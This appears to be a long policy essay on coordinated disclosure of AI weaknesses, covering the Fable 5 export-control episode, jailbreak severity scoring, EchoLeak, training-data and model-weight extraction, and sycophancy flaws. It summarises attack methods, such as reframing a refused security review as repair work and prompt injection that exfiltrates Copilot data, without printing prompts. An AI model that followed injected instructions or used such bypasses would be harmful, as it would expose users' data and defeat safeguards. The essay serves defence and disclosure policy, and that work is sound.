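Publishing a software vulnerability is easier to justify than publishing attacks in some other fields, because vendors can often write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and attackers have a reasonable chance of finding the vulnerability anyway. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He wrote that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed short of abandoning master keys, and locksmiths called him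 irresponsible. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would be worse, because it would help someone build a bomb without helping anyone defend against one.

#### Why openness may help defence less in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe expect disclosure to work less well for AI than for software, mainly because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The "vulnerability" was the habit of recognising people by voice, which no company can patch and few people would want to give up.

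Defenders could try to detect AI-generated material instead, but attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that generates fake news for research, and found that articles that got past Grover's detector stayed harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Even a good detector of AI-generated voices might require monitoring private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people's voices as fake.

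Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers. These companies are the most likely to discover a result on their own, so they need the publication less than a poorly funded attacker does. They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They leave out the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm.

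Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion doesn't transfer directly to attacks on AI systems, because they were mostly thinking about attacks that use AI. A fix for a hosted chatbot, where one exists, reaches every user at once. But when somebody uses a jailbreak to get help with fraud or a weapon, the victims are people outside the chatbot, and if the vendor's fix fails or arrives late, they face the same problems that Shevlane and Dafoe describe.

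Vendors also don't always use the advantage that hosting gives them. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes a public jailbreak, written for an earlier DeepSeek model, that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though the developer had an entire model generation to respond. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for that vendor. It also makes private reporting look like a less attractive alternative, since a vendor that doesn't act on a public attack may not act on a private report.

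### Uplift as a counterfactual quantity

An attack can look frightening without making anyone more dangerous. What matters for the first premise is uplift, the difference between what an attacker can do with the publication and what the same attacker could have done without it. For an attacker $i$, one can write this as

$$U_i = P(\text{success} \mid \text{published}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{not published})$$

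where everything else, including the attacker's other tools, stays the same. The added harm is the sum of $U_i$ over all attackers, with each term multiplied by the damage that attacker would do.

In a hypothetical case, a published exploit raises an expert's chance of success from 80% to 82% and a moderately skilled criminal's from 5% to 40%. The expert is still more dangerous, but publication would add 3.5 expected successes across ten such criminals and only two across a hundred experts. The argument that "the best attackers already know" therefore doesn't settle the matter, because moderately skilled attackers in the Goldilocks zone can gain much more from publication than experts do.

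Nobody can observe the same attacker with and without a published jailbreak, so people have to estimate uplift from a baseline, and they can choose the wrong one. The estimate depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools and how much publishing it raises the attacker's chance of having it. Either can be small while the other is large. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5's safeguards cost so little to break that publishing one more jailbreak would add little, even if the model's answers were dangerous. On the other hand, a secret and very clever jailbreak may only unlock answers that a search engine would give.

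### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, two of the world's most capable AI models went offline for nearly three weeks, partly because of a disagreement about uplift. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

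#### Who told whom

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards within days. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call they had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

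Other accounts make this sound less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials to share a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies also called. Fortune (2026) said it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, and cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

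The two sides also disagree about the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

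#### What the report contained

The security specialist Katie Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper at that point. Anthropic had sent it to her for her opinion, and she says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company was not paying her. She describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

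Moussouris did not consider this a real bypass. Defenders constantly need to find, fix and test vulnerabilities, and she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to help with this without making it worse at defence.

#### How each side judged the severity

According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Lutnick's letter cited fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. In the administration's account, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix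 anything.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later tested this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the June statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

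Anthropic also said Fable had refused because its classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) are deliberately set to block many requests that are probably harmless, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous one. In its view, Amazon's technique had only got into this safety margin.

More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. SC Media reports that they argued Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, who led the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

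Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence in the dispute, and it shows that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers very little. It is less conclusive about the technique, because the researchers used known and planted vulnerabilities, which a weaker model might well find. The government's claim about "full" abilities depends on whether the same technique would have got Fable to find something that no other model could. Stamos said that Amazon made no such claim. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but nobody else can judge the results from an official's summary.

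#### How it ended, and what it cost

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found the changes inadequate and asked for more. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic promised as part of the terms to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement as referring to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which suggests he thought the risks had changed rather than that the original order was a mistake.

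Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was at least partly right about the harm to defenders. Defenders had also lost the use of both models for most of June.

Amazon hadn't published the jailbreak, so none of this harm came from criminals reading about it, and the episode doesn't support the first premise. It does show that a private report can also do harm when its recipients have no agreed way to judge how bad the problem is. Secrecy made this worse. According to Moussouris, her fellow signatories were sure the paper did not justify the order, but they hadn't read it.

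An agreed measure might not have prevented the order. Herrera and Nolan describe months of hostility between the administration and Anthropic, and cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. But an agreed measure would have given both sides a specific question to test, namely what the jailbreak let people do that they couldn't already do.

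### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. An assessor uses it to score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
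| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, whatever its other properties. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it when no fix is likely soon, for instance, or when the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination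 with other open findings.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. In the example, no other tool could find it at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same output from the same kind of jailbreak scores zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers no longer need the model to find it.

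This is the right sense of uplift, and it makes the scale much more useful than judging how alarming an answer looks. A confidential report can keep an attack's discoverability score at zero, while publication raises it to the maximum. A researcher could therefore roughly estimate what publication would add by scoring the attack twice, once as a secret and once as a public method.

One weakness of Anthropic's approach is that it gives less weight to jailbreaks that help only novices. That makes sense for attacks that require an expert at some point, but a jailbreak that gives a little help to a very large number of unskilled people could still do a lot of damage. A published prompt also helps people near the bottom of the Goldilocks zone the most.

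#### Vendors grading their own failures

A more basic objection is that the vendor may assign the score itself, and a high score can mean an expensive emergency, bad publicity or, after June 2026, a government order. The rule against lowering a score protects less than it seems to, because the vendor can influence the score earlier by deciding which existing tools count as comparable.

Amazon's finding is a good test of the scale. By Anthropic's account, every model it tried could reproduce the most serious output, so the capability gain would presumably be zero and the jailbreak would be level 0. Anthropic's own scale would then support the position it had just taken against the government. Uplift is still the right thing to measure, and comparison with other models is a fair way to estimate it, but someone without a stake in the result should choose the baseline and run the comparison.

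Anthropic has gone some way towards this by inviting Amazon, Microsoft and Google to help draft the standard, and by promising to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for software vulnerabilities. Because the Forum is an industry body made up of leading AI developers, its proposal makes it harder for one company to bend the rules but still leaves the industry writing them.

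Independent measures exist, but they don't all measure the same thing. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, how easily it adapts to different subjects, and how dangerous the outputs are. The formula has no term for what attackers could do without the jailbreak. 0DIN gives a technique a higher score if it works on every company's models, while Anthropic might give it a lower one because an attacker who can't break one model can get the same help from another. 0DIN's approach is reasonable for deciding which reports to handle first, but Anthropic's criteria are better for deciding whether publication would help attackers, provided that Anthropic isn't the only one applying them.

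### Publishing part of an attack

The fourth premise is that there is a less harmful way to get most of the benefit. Apart from private reporting, the main candidate is partial publication, in which researchers describe the attack and its results but withhold the prompts or code, or black out the dangerous parts of the model's answers.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI researchers can release basic results, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models or easy-to-use tools, and that each helps different people. A new insight mostly helps capable attackers who simply hadn't thought of it. Code mostly helps less capable ones, since experts could write their own from the paper. Withholding the code therefore stops the least skilled attackers but does little to stop skilled ones.

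While OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to demonstrate that holding the model back was futile. Their success showed that a determined group could copy the model from what OpenAI had published. But most people who might have misused GPT-2 were not going to train it themselves, so the delay could still limit misuse until the students published their copy.

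Withholding attack code may also protect people less than it used to, because an unskilled attacker might now get working code by giving an outline to a capable AI model that doesn't block exploit generation. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports, and for that reason it blocks Fable from generating exploits automatically.

The main drawback of partial publication is that it makes results harder to replicate. In *HELM Safety*, a set of standard safety tests, Stanford researchers complained that outsiders could not corroborate the results of private pre-release evaluations (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024). Withholding the prompts also stops other researchers from trying the attack on another model. If the answers are redacted, readers cannot tell whether a model that appears to comply is giving bad advice, so nobody outside the team can properly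 score the capability gain, which matters most on Anthropic's scale.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, is a typical compromise. It publishes results, such as a 5.7% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets Google's Gemini 4 Neon to help with chemical weapons, but the company keeps the test items private. Gray Swan says it withholds them so that they don't end up in training data and spoil the test. Buyers can compare 54 models, but if a model scores well, they have to trust that Gray Swan's attacks were good.

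Researchers who withhold material can recover some of what is lost by sharing it in full with people who ask and have a good reason. The Grover team published its code but for several months gave the larger versions of the model only to researchers who emailed. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* puts its material on AI and cyber threats through expert review before publication, which may catch dangerous details but doesn't give outsiders a way to check the results. Sharing on request works better for replication, but it favours well-known researchers and institutions, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

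A partial account can also be much more informative than a bare warning. Researchers can usually report how many attempts they made, how often they succeeded, how they judged success, which kind of safeguard failed, and whether weaker models could produce the same answers, all without printing a working prompt. In the Fable dispute, outsiders learned more about the danger from Anthropic's list of models that could reproduce Amazon's results than they would have from the jailbreak itself, and the list was of no use to an attacker. It came out on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls.

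## Which AI weaknesses coordinated disclosure can handle

Coordinated disclosure keeps the public in the dark for a while so that a vendor can repair something. In the meantime, users who might have switched off a feature or moved their data elsewhere don't know that they should. That is a reasonable price to pay if four conditions hold:

1. Somebody identifiable can fix the weakness.
2. They can fix it within a limited time.
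3. The weakness stays secret until then.
4. Publication follows.

If nobody can fix the weakness, or the fix would take many years, delaying publication achieves very little. If the weakness leaks before publication, attackers know about it and users don't. Schneier argued that a vendor has little reason to hurry if it expects the researcher never to publish.

Ordinary software usually meets these conditions. A program has an owner, and a typical vulnerability is a coding mistake that a programmer can correct with a small change. Vulnerabilities often stay secret long enough to be fixed, although estimates of how often others rediscover them vary, and researchers customarily publish afterwards. Exceptions include Spectre and Meltdown, which were vulnerabilities in computer chips. The fixes took a long time to arrive and made computers slower. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argue in *Securing AI*,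 a CSET policy brief, that weaknesses in machine learning will often resemble these exceptions.

### Why AI models strain the conditions

Developers shape a model with data, so when it misbehaves there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of image classifiers, which can be fooled by adding a faint pattern to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this needed extra training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Some defences also create new weaknesses. A classifier that resists attempts to hide a tank may become easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there.

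Even when retraining would work, the vendor may decide that it costs too much. OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 and chose not to retrain the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Lohn and Hoffman conclude that researchers should inform users as well as vendors, because users can often reduce the risk themselves, for example by adding a second sensor or turning off face recognition on a phone. They also wanted disclosures to include working exploits more often, because many models adapt to their users, so a security team can't tell from a version number whether its own copy is vulnerable. They thought including exploits was fairly safe because exploits against machine learning were unreliable outside the laboratory. Their advice to inform users holds up better than this argument, which was reasonable in 2022 but applies poorly to chatbots, where an exploit may be text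 that anyone can paste in.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, are more pessimistic, and call the use of existing reporting methods for AI security "doomed to fail". They point out that the same kinds of attack work on almost every model, so a report that one more model is vulnerable tells people little. They would rather collect reports of the weaknesses attackers actually use. It can also be hard to find the person responsible, because harmful behaviour might come from poisoned data, from another company's model that the vendor built on, or from the surrounding code, and it may be impossible to prove which.

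Since there may be no fix to wait for, Bieringer and colleagues propose "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches for developers to use the next time they strengthen their models. This seems sensible for the steady stream of minor attacks. For a serious one, waiting for the next batch would waste time, and a leaked batch would give attackers a ready-made set of harmful inputs.

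The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI are more hopeful, as they explained in a joint post in September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to report ways around a model's safeguards. They also warned that sorting through the reports could be expensive, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers need mature security management first, because otherwise they may mishandle the reports.

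The NCSC and AISI left open how developers should mitigate a bypass, and how to judge its severity without knowing where customers have deployed the model. Bieringer and colleagues are pessimistic about coordinated disclosure for much the same reasons. It's hard to say whether it can handle AI weaknesses in general, because some are ordinary bugs and others are unsolved research problems.

### EchoLeak, a bug with a CVE number

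In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An attacker could make Copilot send out private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft published an advisory in June under the number CVE-2025-32711. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated it critical and had already installed the fix on its own servers. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the vulnerability in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

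All four conditions held, but the fix still took nearly five months, which Aim Security's co-founder considered very slow. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through the affected apps. This failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were so many possible routes. Microsoft had a fix ready by April, but its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May.

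EchoLeak is only partly a conventional bug. Willison (2025) called it a variant of a prompt injection attack that had already turned up in a dozen products. Each product gave a model access to private data and a way to send data out, and exposed the model to text from strangers. A vendor can block the route by which data leaves one product, and coordinated disclosure is a good way to get the vendor to do so. But no vendor can yet guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, so the next product built this way may well have a similar vulnerability that needs its own CVE number.

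### Training data extracted from ChatGPT

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that a simple but odd prompt made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and reproduce parts of its training data, sometimes including real people's contact details. They recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200 (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*).

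One of the researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July while working on something else. By 31 July the team had realised that the output was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company and published on 28 November, 90 days after sending the draft. CPO Magazine wrote that OpenAI had reportedly patched the exploit, and that journalists who tried it got different results or normal answers. OpenAI had made no public statement, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had fixed.

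The attack nearly became public before OpenAI knew about it. In early August, several other people independently found the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it, but they didn't realise that they were looking at training data.

The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, explains why a patch might not achieve much. OpenAI could easily block the exploit, which was a strange prompt. The underlying vulnerability is that language models memorise some of their training data and people can push them out of their trained behaviour. That is much harder to fix, and someone might exploit it with a completely different prompt.

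In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got four commercial models to recite copyrighted books. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok didn't need a jailbreak. Most of the experiments recovered far less, usually under 10% of a book.

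Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 that they would publish after 90 days. All but xAI acknowledged the message. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot, though the researchers don't suggest that this was a response to the disclosure. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended, but the researchers published anyway.

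Publishing without waiting longer was probably right. More waiting would have helped only if the vendors were close to a fix, and there was no sign of that. Authors and courts had good reason to want the results, because several copyright lawsuits depend partly on whether models memorise books. Publication also did little to help pirates, who have much easier ways to get a Harry Potter novel. The decision would have been harder if the method had reliably produced people's medical records.

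### Part of a model recovered through its interface

Vendors often keep the size and internal details of their models secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out some of these details by querying OpenAI's models.

The attack uses a fact about how language models choose the next word. Given a prompt $p$, the model computes an internal list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

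$$z = W\,g(p)$$

The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but the score lists for all possible prompts lie in a space of at most $h$ dimensions, where $h$ is typically a few thousand. Someone who can reconstruct enough of these lists can measure the dimension of that space, which reveals $h$ and gives a clue to the size of the whole model. With more work, they can recover $W$ itself, up to a change of coordinates. The team did this for two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20. They estimated that it would cost less than $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't try, to keep that model's weights secure.

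The team's blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates the first working version of the attack to November 2023. In December the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular services that were not, in case a variant worked on them. OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted anything from its models, and later confirmed that the results were correct. The researchers deleted the data they had extracted and, at OpenAI's request, left the size of the GPT-3.5 models out of the paper. By the time they published it in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

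Coordinated disclosure worked well here, mainly because the vendors could fix the problem without retraining a model. The attack depended on optional features of the interface, and cost a tenth as much when the attacker could use two of them together. The vendors could restrict these features within a few months, although this inconvenienced other developers who used them for legitimate purposes.

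They may not have had much longer, because another research group found the same vulnerability at about the same time, and Carlini and colleagues expected malicious actors to find it too. This case and the ChatGPT case both suggest that simple attacks on popular AI products don't stay secret for long, though two cases are too few to show how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered.

Other ways of copying a model are harder to block. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers trained their own copies of commercial embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. They told the vendors, Cohere and OpenAI, more than a month before posting the paper. They withheld the copies and the training code, but offered access to other researchers on request. The attack uses the same outputs that paying customers receive, so the vendors had no optional feature to remove.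 The notice gave them time to prepare for publication, but probably not enough to fix the weakness.

### Whether vendors can patch jailbreaks

Google doesn't accept jailbreaks in its vulnerability disclosure programme and asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead. In an AI Frontiers article, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

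There is good evidence both for and against the view that the underlying problem needs long-term research. AISI has broken every system it tested, which fits that view, but some newer models took its testers much longer to break. Davies attributes such gains to investment in safeguards, and finds that more capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. Vendors can also act quickly when they have to, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 shutdown.

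Separating exploits from vulnerabilities, as the ChatGPT team did, resolves much of this disagreement. Google is right that nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, but coordinated disclosure only requires that vendors can block particular techniques, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave rightly say they can often do within weeks. Google's view is a good reason not to promise a complete fix by a fixed date, but it doesn't justify refusing reports. A thumbs-down button can't replace a reporting channel, because it only lets users flag a bad answer and gives them no place to explain the method.

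However, the reply holds only if vendors can block a whole class of jailbreaks. Some models have so many universal jailbreaks that blocking only the exact prompt in a report achieves very little. Anthropic's new classifier stops almost every use of the technique that Amazon reported, but it's less clear how well it handles similar attacks. Vendors could find out by letting the researcher try variations before calling the problem fixed.

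### Jailbreaks that work on several vendors' models

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. The disclosure project disclose.io, in its newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), treats universal jailbreaks of leading models as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug. A flaw in a software library can similarly affect many products, but the library's maintainer can write one patch for everyone to install, whereas each AI vendor has to adjust its own safeguards.

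When a weakness affects several vendors, it is hard to say when an embargo should end. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. He got only an automated reply. If a researcher had to wait until every affected vendor had a fix, a company that ignores reports could keep the other vendors' customers uninformed indefinitely. But if the researcher publishes the full method once the fastest vendor is ready, attackers can use it on the slower ones.

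A reasonable compromise is to give every vendor the same deadline, then publish the results and the kind of defence that works, but withhold the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues gave their four vendors a common deadline, but they described their method quite fully. This was acceptable because book extraction isn't very dangerous.

A researcher may not be free to warn the other vendors. According to AI Frontiers, the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for jailbreaks don't clearly allow someone to report the same jailbreak to a second company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this. The NCSC and AISI say more research is needed on how to handle attacks that transfer between models, but letting researchers tell everyone affected seems like an obvious start.

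### Weaknesses in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, so its developer can't recall or patch the copies already released. The researchers who extracted data from ChatGPT also studied open models, and sent early drafts to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA. Those developers could use the findings when training their next models, but couldn't fix the old ones. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised some books so thoroughly that people can extract them nearly whole from any downloaded copy.

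When an open-weight model has a weakness, only the people who run copies of it can protect those copies. A hospital that has adapted a Llama model for medical use, for instance, can add a filter, restrict what the model has access to, or switch to another model. But nobody has a list of everyone who runs a copy, so the only way to tell them all is to publish the weakness.

Lohn and Hoffman compare this to old software that the vendor no longer supports. The UK's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because it still relied on Windows XP, which had no patch for the vulnerability. They also note that the British government doesn't disclose vulnerabilities in unsupported software or in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing one hole in it does no good. Applying that rule to AI could leave many users unaware of the risks they were taking.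 When a weakness endangers the people running a model, it makes more sense to give the developer and the main hosting companies a short private warning and then publish advice on reducing the risk.

Jailbreaks are different, because the person running a copy of the model may be the attacker. Publishing the prompt would then help the attacker, and nobody could use it to protect the public. Under its disclosure policy, Transluce may withhold details that would mostly help malicious actors, such as instructions for chemical or biological weapons, especially when the model is open-weight and nobody can patch it.

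Withholding a jailbreak prompt protects against the least skilled attackers, who could paste it in but lack the skill to retrain a model. It may not prevent much harm, though, because someone with a model's files can retrain it to remove the safeguards. *Policy Pulse* warns that disclosure programmes now have to take such uncontrolled versions into account. Withholding the prompt still has little downside, since a warning that the safeguards are weak is enough for almost everyone other than attackers.

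### Sycophancy and other behavioural flaws

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can do harm without an attacker, for example when a chatbot agrees with somebody's delusions. It therefore doesn't fit the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

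In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a separate process for problems like this. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. This is narrower than Longpre and colleagues' definition, because it depends on what the developer meant the model to do.

One bad answer usually isn't enough to show a flaw, since people expect models to make some mistakes. A developer learns almost nothing from one email that a spam filter missed, but a reliable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Similarly, one flattering answer proves little about a chatbot, so a researcher would need to measure how often it flatters people across a fair sample of conversations.

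Under the proposal, the researcher sends the vendor a set of inputs and outputs. The vendor compares them with the model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and known limits. If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can look at the vendor's confidential data if necessary. This would improve on cases like Uzonyi's, where only the vendor could check the evidence.

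The weak point is that the vendor writes the model card, so if it promises very little, very few problems will count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's model, which Mistral meant other developers to build on. To limit this problem, they would add a use to the model's scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the vendor never intended that use. This would probably cover sycophancy in a popular chatbot, provided that someone other than the vendor decided which uses were common.

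Cattell and colleagues also want researchers to report flaws privately to the vendor first, but this is hard to justify for sycophancy. Publishing the flaw wouldn't help attackers, and users could start being more careful as soon as they heard about it. The best argument for advance notice is that the vendor might find a mistake in the research, as OpenAI could have done with requilence's supposed data leak. That would take a few days or weeks, so it doesn't justify a three-month embargo.

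#### Transluce's policy

Transluce adopted a policy along these lines on 27 August 2026. It counts a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability if it meets three requirements:

- People widely agree that the problem is undesirable, and it is clearly defined.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would gain meaningful uplift from it.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

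Transluce uses coordinated disclosure for traditional security bugs and a small number of severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers if the weakness is likely to affect their models.

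Transluce classes most other problems with a model's behaviour, including sycophancy, manipulation and hate speech, as behavioural flaws. For these, it decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just stop people from choosing a safer product. Transluce may also skip the notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith researchers), or has a record of retaliating against them.

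Transluce's policy is sensible and covers most of the right questions. Oddly, though, a problem must be fixable to count as a security vulnerability. Taken literally, this rule would class a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix as a mere behavioural flaw, even though it could be more dangerous than one with an easy fix. In practice, Transluce could still withhold the details under its exception for harmful information.

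It would be clearer to decide the timing of disclosure separately from the level of detail. How long a researcher waits should depend on whether someone can fix the problem soon, and how much detail they publish should depend on whether an attacker could use it. A researcher who found an unfixable jailbreak in an open-weight model would then warn people promptly but keep the prompt private. A researcher who measured sycophancy in a chatbot could publish everything, including the test questions, as soon as the vendor had a chance to check the numbers.

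## How long to keep a weakness secret

Even when a vendor can fix a weakness, the researcher has to decide how long to wait before publishing it. A longer embargo gives the vendor more time to write and test a fix, but it also gives attackers more time to find the weakness on their own and use it against people who don't know it exists.

### The cost of waiting

The simplest way to estimate the risk of rediscovery is to assume that other people find the weakness at a constant monthly rate $r$. The chance that nobody finds it within $t$ months is then $e^{-rt}$, so the chance that somebody does is

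$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

The rates used here are illustrative, not measured. At $r = 0.02$, a three-month embargo carries a risk of about 6%. At $r = 0.20$, the risk is about 45%, and shortening the embargo to one month would cut it to about 18%.

The 18% covers only the first month, after which everyone can read about the weakness, so a high $r$ does not by itself make the one-month embargo much safer. A shorter embargo helps only if it speeds up the fix or lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

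Suppose that users can do nothing until the fix arrives, and that anyone who rediscovers the weakness is an attacker. If the embargo lasts until the fix arrives at $t$ months, the average time for which an attacker knows about the unfixed weakness (counting zero when nobody finds it) is

$$t - \frac{1 - e^{-rt}}{r}$$

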